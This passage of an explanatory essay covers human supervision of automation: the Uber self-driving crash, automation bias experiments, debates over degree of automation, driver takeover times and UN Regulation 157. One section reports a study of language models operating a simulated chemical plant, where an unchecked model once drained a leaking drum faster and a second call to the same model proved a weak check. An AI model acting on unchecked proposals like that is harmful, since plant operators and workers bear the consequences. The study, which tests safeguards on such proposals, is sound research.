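In signal detection terms, Uber had accepted more misses by the machine in return for fewer needless emergency stops, and it relied on the operator to catch what the machine missed. This division can be reasonable if the operator is watching. She was looking down, towards her phone, for roughly a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The alert came two-tenths of a second before the impact, too late to help anyone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

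It is less clear than people often assume how reliable the car had seemed to her. *The New York Times* reported soon afterwards that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions. But an operator could intervene for minor problems on most trips and still go months without a life-threatening failure. She had also supervised the car on this route many times.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about their complacency. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but the company rarely reviewed the video. Glances at a phone are precursors to a crash, and an hour spent watching the recordings might have revealed the problem before anyone got hurt.

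### Checking that someone is watching

Railways have tried to monitor attention for much longer than carmakers. The usual device requires a driver to hold down a pedal or handle, or to press something at intervals, and stops the train if the driver does not respond. On British main lines it waits for 60 seconds without activity and then allows another five for a response, according to Mok's *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (2024). At 125 miles an hour a train covers about 3.6 kilometres in that time. Drivers easily get into the habit of pressing the pedal without thinking, and they can also defeat the device. In Australia in 2013, two coal train drivers disabled theirs and read a newspaper. Before the tram accident at Croydon in 2016, which killed seven people, the driver had lost awareness but was still pressing the control handle, so the safety device did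 not react.

Mok proposes a system that would detect closed eyes and respond in two seconds instead of 65. These are design figures, not results from trains in service, but the reasoning is sound. A pedal measures attention poorly and, as with the valve, a better threshold cannot make up for that.

Carmakers began with similar proxies. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared the Level 2 systems of seven manufacturers around 2017. Most used the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane to gauge attention, and only General Motors used a camera facing the driver. Judging by owners' videos, Tesla's system showed an inattentive driver a message to hold the wheel, beeped after 15 seconds, and turned on the hazard lights after 37, by which time a car at 70 miles an hour has travelled over a kilometre.

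Some evidence suggests that reminders change behaviour. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles. They set off 3,858 attention warnings, usually responded within about three seconds, and let fewer warnings escalate as they gained experience. The institute's president praised the reminders but thought better safeguards were needed to turn the quick responses into more attentive driving.

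Even a driver whose eyes are on the road may not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for half an hour, until it failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. The drivers had been told what the car could not do, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of them crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. An eye-tracking camera would have rated them attentive, because it can check detection but not judgement.

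### Shorter watches, more people, or no watch

Mackworth found that his subjects' performance did not decline when they alternated half an hour of work with half an hour of rest. Control rooms and ships with enough staff can rotate people this way, though information can be lost at each change of watch. A driver alone in a car has nobody to swap with. A half-hour limit would not have saved Herzberg either, because the car had been driving itself for less than half an hour and its operator was distracted throughout the trip.

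Uber had put two people in each test car until a few months before the crash, and it went back to two afterwards. A second person makes it much harder for the operator to watch a phone for a third of the trip, as the operator in the crash did. The second person may not be a fully independent check, though, because two people who talk to each other, or who each rely on the other to watch, tend to miss the same things.

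The most direct remedy is to stop asking people to supervise reliable machines, for example by skipping Level 2. Cabrall and colleagues surveyed influential studies of human supervision for advice on keeping people engaged. Under about 5 per cent of the studies recommended avoiding the supervisory role, while around 70 per cent or more recommended supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of the surroundings. These figures show how often researchers recommend each approach, not how well it works. Researchers who study supervisors also mostly work in settings where someone has already decided to use one, so they may be less likely to recommend avoiding the role.

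## Judging: machine decisions and the human check

Many systems sound an alarm, diagnose the fault and choose a response, leaving the operator only to check the choice. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people may be unable to do this check.

### A computer chosen because it decides better

Bainbridge argued that operators have "an impossible task" when they must check the decisions of a computer installed because human judgement wasn't good enough. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore can't keep up and confirm that each decision follows the rules, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. That means relying on the same human judgement that was considered inadequate.

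Suppose a computer now chooses the tank's target temperature as well as holding it, and it lowers the target from 80 °C to 74 when the operator would have left it at 80. Suppose also that these are the only two choices, that the computer picks the wrong one 2 per cent of the time and the operator 10 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 11.6 per cent of cases, and the computer will be right in about 84 per cent of those. If the operator overrules it every time they disagree, the error rate rises from 2 per cent to 10, and if she never does, it stays at 2. She improves on the computer only if she can recognise the disagreements in which it is wrong.

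An operator can sometimes check a decision she couldn't have made herself, because checking may be easier than deciding. She might see at once that a temperature is too hot for the tank's lining, even if she couldn't work out the best series of temperatures for the batch. She may also know something the computer doesn't, such as that a technician has taken the backup pump apart. Bainbridge's argument is weaker in these cases, but they cover only some errors. A target of 74 that is safe but ruins the product would pass both checks.

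Bainbridge's remedy was to have the computer decide by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace it back to the step where the disagreement began. But checking the computer can add to the operator's workload. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

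### Results come after the decision

An operator who sees only the temperature can't follow the computer's decisions. Suppose a change in coolant flow takes 20 minutes to have its full effect and the computer makes a new decision every minute. At any moment, about 20 decisions have yet to show their full effect. If the temperature begins to climb, the decision responsible may be 20 minutes old. The operator can then stop using the computer, but it is too late to prevent that decision.

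She also gets a biased sample of results. If she rejects a proposed shutdown and nothing happens, the proposal was probably wrong. But if she approves it, the tank cools, and she may never find out whether the shutdown was necessary unless someone inspects the equipment. An operator who approves every shutdown will therefore keep seeing safe tanks, however poor the computer's judgement is.

### Advice, consent and veto

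Designers have three main ways to give the operator a say before the result occurs. The computer can advise and leave the action to the operator, act if the operator consents, or act unless the operator vetoes the action. These correspond to levels 4, 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation.

Suppose the tank's cooling weakens and the computer diagnoses a failed pump and proposes to start the backup. The liquid will reach its limit in ten minutes, and fresh coolant needs two minutes to take effect. Starting the backup by hand takes three minutes, but the computer can do it almost instantly.

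| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | What the operator must know | Latest time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The backup stays off | Whether the diagnosis is right, and how to start the backup | Minute 5 |
| Consent | The backup stays off | Whether the diagnosis is right, and what the computer will do once it has approval | Minute 8 |
| Veto | The backup starts | That the computer is about to act, and whether there is a good reason to stop it | When the veto period ends, perhaps minute 1 |

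Consent gives her three more minutes to decide than advice does, because the computer carries out the action. With a veto, the designer sets her deadline by choosing the waiting period. The wait could run until minute 8, but the designer may prefer a shorter one because the liquid is getting hotter in the meantime.

The arrangements also differ in what happens if the operator is out of the room. Suppose the alarm from the previous section, which is right 9 per cent of the time, proposes a shutdown. If a missed failure costs 1,000 and a needless shutdown costs 100, doing nothing costs 0.09 × 1,000 = 90 on average and shutting down costs 0.91 × 100 = 91, so the default hardly matters. If a needless shutdown costs only 10, shutting down costs about 9 on average. A veto, which lets the shutdown go ahead by default, is then clearly better than consent for an operator who may not answer.

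Bainbridge also had doubts about advice. She expected people who follow it to react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than people who work out the steps themselves. If the operator merely passes the computer's instructions on to the equipment, the computer could do that more reliably. The same argument could apply to requiring the operator's consent when the operator approves everything.

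### Following a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on its silence, without adequate checking. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured it with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, a student had to identify it and order the right repair while doing two small side tasks. Readings such as tank levels and flows stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the researchers could record which readings each student checked.

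One group worked without help. A second received an automatic diagnosis, and a third received a diagnosis and a list of recommended actions. The fourth had an aid that carried out the whole repair once the student consented. The researchers told the students with aids that the diagnoses were highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each one. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks and then got one wrong.

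While the diagnoses were correct, the students with aids identified nearly all the faults, compared with about 91 per cent for the group without. On the wrong diagnosis the order reversed:

| Group | Students who got the fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Repair with consent | 5 of 14 |

The differences between the three aids could be due to chance. Across all three, 18 of 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis for a fault that almost everyone could identify without help.

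The aids may still have been worth having. If users catch 57 per cent of wrong diagnoses and get everything else right, an aid improves overall accuracy as long as more than about 80 per cent of its diagnoses are correct. This assumes that users would be no more careful with a worse aid and that all errors are equally harmful. An error that the aid introduces into an easy case might do more harm than the errors it prevents in hard ones.

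Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many had looked without taking in what they saw. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

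A second experiment tested this suspicion. Eighty-eight students used the aid that needed consent, and the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after a wrong diagnosis to ask what the students had seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened all of these readings but could not report them correctly, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. The remaining student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed it anyway.

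This is a problem for companies that use a record of checks to show that someone is supervising. Based on a log of the readings each student opened, 11 of the 18 students in the first experiment and 5 of the 11 in the second would have appeared to be supervising properly.

The second experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to show users an error early. Half the students had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed a later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered over the session, but they went on checking more thoroughly. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in a row before the later error made no significant difference. Without such a demonstration, users learn slowly that an aid can fail. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, two users in three will see no error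 in their first 20 diagnoses.

The figures don't establish a general rate of automation bias. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in two earlier studies with a similar task. All these participants had used an aid for only hours, whereas a control room operator may have used one for years.

### Does the arrangement change how people check?

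Students whose aid carried out the repair ordered it after 21 seconds on average, while those with the other two aids took about 28. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so the difference in speed came from the students. The most complicated faults could be confirmed only by adjusting the system and watching its response, and the faster students tended to skip this check. An aid that acts once the student consents gives more reason to hurry than one that only advises, because the sooner the student approves, the sooner the whole job is done.

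A fixed veto period removes the reward for hurrying. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, with essentially the same task, in which the most automated aid acted by itself if nobody stopped it in time. Its users spent longer checking than people who received only recommendations, and they coped better when the aid later broke down completely. The fixed waiting time may explain this. But Manzey and colleagues warn that the result is hard to interpret, because the groups worked under different time pressure and practice had strong effects.

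Wrong advice from automation can mislead professionals too. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail, which call for different responses. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice didn't fit. Their performance suffered more with the aid that recommended a response.

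### Eighteen experiments, ranked

The pilots' results suggest that a mistake does more harm when automation has taken over more of the judgement. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call a general version of this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but make things worse when it fails. Their main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning had criticised for including so few professionals.

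The experiments measured different things, such as time, errors and questionnaire scores, and many did not report how large their effects were, so the reviewers converted the results to ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the designs twice, once from least to most automated and once by performance. They treated two designs as tied on performance unless the difference was statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of designs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

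For example, three designs form three pairs. If performance rises with automation in all three, tau is 1. If one pair goes the other way, it is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. A correction applies when there are ties. The reviewers then averaged tau across the experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
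| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The signs fit the lumberjack effect, although the workload result was just short of significance. The sizes are harder to interpret because ranks discard how large each effect was. A design that is two seconds slower and one that is two minutes slower receive the same rank if both differences are significant. A small experiment that misses a real effect counts as a tie, which pulls the average towards zero. The method also gives an experiment with two designs as much weight as one with five.

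To find where the drawbacks begin, the reviewers picked out six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also selects the action. In this group, the figure for routine performance rose to 0.68 and the figure for manual performance fell to −0.90. The reviewers concluded that the drawbacks are most likely when automation moves from the second of the four stages to the third, and they advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions where a return to manual control matters.

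The −0.90 deserves some suspicion. Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured manual performance after a failure, both from the reviewers' own group in Berlin. In one of these, the first life-support experiment, students who had received recommended actions returned to manual control as successfully as those who had received only a diagnosis. Only the students whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse, and Manzey and colleagues called the signs of this "weak". In the ranking, this result became a tau of about −0.8. It also came from automating the action rather than the choice of action, so it doesn't support a boundary between analysis and selection. The icing experiment with pilots supports that boundary better, as does Rovira and colleagues' study of military command decisions, in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended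 a specific choice.

### Nuclear operators and a valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close during the tests, more automation did not significantly affect how well the crews dealt with it. This appears to be the study mentioned earlier in which more automation improved operators' awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

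They had been moving towards this view for some time. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalyse four simulator studies, one of which appears to be the experiment they published in 2020. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect workload, awareness or the response to failures. In a 2009 study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the crews supported it when systems failed. The researchers identified 17 episodes in which operators had probably lost track of events. Experts examined these episodes, and the researchers reported that they did not find the expected drop in performance. In the fourth study, they tried to assign levels of automation to six realistic scenarios by counting what the automatic devices did, and found that they could justify almost any classification.

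In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of professional operators but raised five objections:

- The procedure system never failed. A valve failed, and a working aid ought to help a crew deal with a faulty valve.
- The awareness test asked which measurements mattered at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
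- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which is what the lumberjack effect predicts, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether a gain in routine work came with a loss after failure.

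The first objection seems decisive against the claim that the experiment refutes the lumberjack effect. The Three Mile Island operators illustrate the second, since they knew that the relief valve mattered and believed it was shut. The fourth can be roughly quantified. If eight crews each work under two conditions, a difference must be about 1.2 times its own standard deviation for a standard test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so the test could easily miss a moderate harm.

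The nuclear experiment found no sign that crews with automated procedures handle valve and pump failures worse. This is useful to designers and mildly reassuring, since such failures happen in every plant. But the experiment provides no evidence about crews whose procedure system skips a step or recommends the wrong one.

The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about that. In its measure of manual performance, "failure" meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to do its work themselves. Operators notice when a screen goes blank, but a wrong diagnosis looks the same on the screen as a correct one. The icing experiment did test wrong advice on professionals in a realistic simulator, but neither side's table counts it as evidence about failure. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary lists it only under routine performance, where it has a perfect score.

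The two sides were therefore partly arguing about what an automation failure is. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of such failures that covers both technical faults and problems on the human side. One commentator replied that methodological and conceptual errors left their case against the lumberjack effect unsupported, and that the classification didn't clearly set out the many barriers that can stop a failure from becoming an accident. Another thought the classification could guide research, but found that its categories overlapped and didn't separate causes from effects. This commentator also recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect.

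Designers probably have reason to keep the cases separate, however they are classified. An aid for the tank might stop working, misdiagnose a healthy pump, or give sound advice about a pump that has failed. The student experiments bear on the first two cases and the nuclear experiment on the third. Neither side has tested professionals who receive a wrong diagnosis from an aid they have relied on for years.

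### Language models in a simulated plant

Researchers now also use large language models to diagnose faults and choose responses, and have begun to automate the check. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tried this on a simulated chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone. The plant has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and five pumps with standbys. Eleven independent safety functions can override the commands, and the language model can't switch them off.

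A statistical monitor watches 42 signals, including the outputs of the controllers, so it can detect control effort as well as results. When it finds something abnormal, the system ranks the possible faults and looks up the relevant equipment. A language model then proposes up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump or lowering the feed rate. The researchers compared five ways of handling the proposal:

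- Carry it out if it is a valid command, without judging its effects.
- Ask the same language model, in a second call, whether the proposal is sensible.
- Simulate the next 30 minutes on a copy of the plant, and compare the result with doing nothing.
- Apply fixed rules. The proposal must cite evidence from a trusted record, name the hazard and follow the operating procedure. The model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence.
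- Apply the rules and the simulation together.

They tested four small language models on 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without any intervention the plant shut down in 18. When the system made one decision for each new alarm or failed pump, the number of shutdowns was:

| Check on the proposal | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
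| Second call to the same model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

For the first three models, most of the improvement came from acting at all, and the checks changed little. Many of the rescues were simple, since a failed pump with a healthy standby mainly needs someone to start the standby. The rules helped the weakest model a great deal, perhaps by prompting it to act rather than by blocking bad proposals. Without the rules, it did nothing in the four scenarios with a single failed pump, but when it had to fill in the record they required, it started the standby within two and a half minutes.

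Checks mattered more when GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. There were then nine shutdowns with no check, eleven with the second call, five with the simulation and five with the rules. In one scenario, the unchecked model lowered the target level of a leaking storage drum, which drained it faster. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when nobody intervened. Using the simulation led to a different response that kept the plant running.

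The second call to the same model comes closest to the situation Bainbridge described, in which the checker has no better standard than the decision-maker. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that the two calls may share errors. The simulation avoids part of the problem by comparing predicted outcomes before the decision takes effect. But in these tests it used an exact copy of the plant, including the true state of any active faults. No real operator or company has such a copy, and Vyas and Mercangöz did not test what happens when the model of the plant is slightly wrong.

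Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two shutdowns may be chance. The savings they report, $209,000 to $265,000 for the first three models with a check, depend mostly on an assumed charge of $20,000 per shutdown. They also compared the models with a plant that nobody was operating. They did not test human operators, who would presumably have started some of the same standby pumps, so the results don't show whether a language model judges faults better or worse than a person does.

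The simulation also paused while the language model worked. With Mistral and the simulated look ahead, an average decision took 405 seconds. The fastest fault, a failed reflux pump, shut the plant down about 414 seconds after it began, and the monitor needed up to two minutes to confirm a fault of this kind. On a running plant, an average decision would therefore have come too late, even without a person to approve it. GPT-5 nano with the rules took 28 seconds, which would leave an operator a few minutes to decide whether to approve the decision.

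## Handing control from machine to human

An operator who takes over from the automation has to run the process herself, rather than just check a proposed repair and accept or reject it. She usually takes over because the automation can no longer run the process, and she may have spent hours doing something else beforehand.

### Five steps and a deadline

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads a book. Two crashed cars block the lane ahead, and the car asks the driver to take over. To get past them safely she has to:

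1. notice the request
2. look up and rebuild a picture of the situation, including any traffic beside and behind her
3. decide whether to brake or change lanes
4. brake or steer
5. stabilise the car, so that she doesn't miss the crash only to swerve into the barrier

All of this has to fit into the time budget, which is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which action still prevents harm:

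noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + stabilising ≤ time budget

The sum is slightly too high because the steps overlap. For instance, she can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

The time available to take over depends heavily on how the transfer begins. In a planned handover, the point where automation ends is known in advance. If a car at 130 km/h announces the end of automated driving 2 kilometres ahead, the driver has 55 seconds. In a requested takeover, the car meets a limit that wasn't known in advance, and the time available is limited by the range of its sensors. A car at 100 km/h that detects the crashed cars from 200 metres gives its driver about seven seconds. In an unannounced failure, the driver gets no request and has to notice the fault from its effects, such as the car drifting out of its lane.

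Some takeover requests come so late that they are hardly better than no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two vehicles reached the limits of their automated steering and issued takeover requests about half a second before they left their lanes.

### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first braking or steering, so it excludes the time needed to stabilise the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation is for group averages, and individual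 drivers vary more.

Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives an idea of what matters most:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Request by sound instead of only on a screen | −1.41 |

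The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound come from only a few studies each. The first row mostly reflects drivers taking their time when they have it, checking their mirrors or adjusting their seats before taking over. The group that averaged nearly 20 seconds had been given a 60-second countdown.

The figure of 2.72 seconds is probably too optimistic for ordinary driving. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and people were about a second faster the second time, whereas a car's owner might get a request to take over once a month. The averages excluded participants who never responded, and only five of the studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show what time budget is safe, because crashes come from the slowest drivers, not the average ones. But *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* cites about 2.72 seconds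 as what is generally considered the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without any emergency. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to resume control. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 miles an hour. Those who were reading were slower, and their times varied more. The 25.7 seconds shows how long a handover may take at the end of a planned stretch of automated driving if the car doesn't convey any urgency, but not how fast that driver could have reacted to a crash ahead.

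More recently, researchers have tried to calculate the budget from the takeover time. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommendations left about 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. They also found that budgets can be too long, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

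*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) offers limited evidence on how big the buffer should be. In its experiment, 57 people each went through nine simulated takeovers at 100 km/h, always starting seven seconds from a crash. Takeovers went best when drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after taking control. But since everyone started with seven seconds, those were the drivers who reacted within one or two seconds. They may have done well because they had more time left, or because people who react quickly are also better at avoiding crashes. An experiment that gave slow drivers a longer budget could separate these explanations.

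### Hands on the wheel

Many cars check whether a driver is ready by sensing hands on the wheel. This is easy to measure but is poor evidence of judgement, because drivers can take hold of the wheel before they understand the situation. The review by Liang and colleagues cites evidence that the time people take to get physically ready changes little from one situation to another, possibly because the movement is close to a reflex. Working out what to do ought to take longer in heavy traffic than on an empty road, so the time taken to get physically ready probably doesn't show how long that takes.

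Liang and colleagues therefore prefer to time the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10 per cent. This is better, but a startled driver can also turn the wheel that far. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which people under heavy mental load or with little time reacted quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering hard.

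In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025), 24 people slept in a simulated car for up to an hour and then had 30 seconds to take over. Drivers who woke from the deeper stages of sleep made more driving errors than those already awake, but takeover times clearly increased only after the lightest sleep. Someone who judged the drivers by takeover time alone would therefore have missed the problem after deeper sleep. Those drivers' hearts beat faster, as if they were alert, while their brain activity still partly resembled sleep.

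The participants had slept only about four hours the night before, so the effect may be larger than after an ordinary nap. But aviation guidelines recommend waiting 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. Tomzig and colleagues cite an Air Canada flight in 2011 on which the first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking. The incident that followed injured seven passengers, and investigators identified the lingering effects of sleep as the main cause.

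Alert drivers also need time for their actions to take effect. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied recordings of people taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. They measured time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 30 metres closing at 5 metres a second gives a time to collision of six seconds. In 2,031 cases the gap was still closing when the automation switched off, and in 78.5 per cent of those the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

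This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse, because Wang and Zhou picked out cases in which the car was already getting closer and would have continued to until the brakes took effect. In about two-thirds of all takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had also begun to act before the automation switched off. The recordings show that the danger often peaks a second or so after control passes to the driver, but not what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

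### The slowest driver in 125

A distribution of takeover times shows the danger from slow drivers more clearly than an average does. The times are skewed, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has roughly this shape.

As an illustration, suppose that the median takeover time is 3 seconds and that the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. These are invented figures, though not far from the experiments. The chance that a driver needs more than 10 seconds is the chance that a standard bell curve exceeds

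(ln 10 − ln 3) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.41

which is about 0.8 per cent, or one driver in 125. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. With a 7-second budget, about 4.5 per cent of drivers would be too late.

The mean in this example is 3.4 seconds. An engineer who knew the mean and standard deviation but assumed a normal distribution would expect about one driver in 7,000 to need more than 10 seconds. If the median stays at 3 seconds but the standard deviation of the logarithms rises to 0.7, the share of drivers who need more than 10 seconds rises from 0.8 to about 4.3 per cent. That may be why the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to look at the range of takeover times as well as the average.

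Giving drivers more time to take over helps, but a driver who has fainted cannot take over however long the car waits. If one takeover request in 125 fails, a fleet that makes a million requests a year would have 8,000 occasions a year when nobody is driving. The car therefore needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which it performs by itself to reach a safer state when nobody takes over. Usually it slows down and stops.

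### The rules in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets international rules for cars that keep their lane and control their speed without supervision. It first limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130. Its main rules for returning control to the driver are:

- Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must ask early enough to stop before it gets there if nobody takes over.
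- After an unplanned event or a failure, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
- It must keep driving while it waits, although it may slow down, and it must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds.
- If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It must allow at least 10 seconds first, unless there is a severe failure.
- During the manoeuvre it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on.

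These rules imply a minimum distance for a planned handover. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres while it waits 10 seconds for the driver, and needs another 163 metres to stop with the maximum normal braking. It therefore has to issue the takeover request at least 524 metres, or 19 seconds, before the end of the road. At 60 km/h the distance is about 200 metres. A car that slows down while it waits needs less distance.

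Under the regulation, when a driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the car may switch off its automation only if it also confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road. She can still override the automation by steering firmly. Throughout the drive, the car must check for signs that she is available, such as blinking or deliberate movements. If it doesn't detect at least two such signs within 30 seconds, it must warn her, which would rule out the naps in Tomzig's experiment.

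Even so, gaze is only a better proxy. The drivers who crashed while looking straight at an obstacle in Victor's test-track study would probably have passed the check. The car also can't always wait 10 seconds for a response. If a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, the car has to brake by itself.

### Is Level 3 a sensible category?

Regulation 157 requires more than the SAE definition of Level 3. The SAE definition relies on the expectation that the driver "will respond appropriately" when the car signals for help. It allows the car to have a minimal-risk manoeuvre but does not require one.

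Inagaki and Sheridan, in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2019), objected to this expectation. A driver who is allowed to do something else may be unable to respond in time, and the definition doesn't specify what happens then. One improvement they considered was having the car make itself safe when the driver fails to respond.

The objection seems right, because in the lognormal example one driver in 125 fails to meet SAE's expectation. A defender of Level 3 could reply that a car that can always make itself safe is a Level 4 car and doesn't need the driver at all. This reply has some merit, but a driver can still reach a safer state than the car can. Stopping in a live motorway lane is much better than carrying on with nobody in charge, but another vehicle may run into the stationary car. A driver who takes over can get to the next exit. So it makes sense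 for a car to request a takeover first and stop only if it has to, provided that drivers respond often enough to keep such stops rare.

Few people have driven a Level 3 car. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024. The systems worked mainly in slow or dense motorway traffic. In December 2025 China approved its first two Level 3 models, for limited use in Beijing and Chongqing. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because of modest demand and high costs.

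Mercedes turned instead to a more capable Level 2 system. That avoids asking a driver who is reading to take over within seconds, but it brings back the problem of getting people to watch a machine that rarely fails.

### Air France 447

Pilots, unlike drivers, train for takeovers and normally work in pairs. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall, a loss of lift from the wings.

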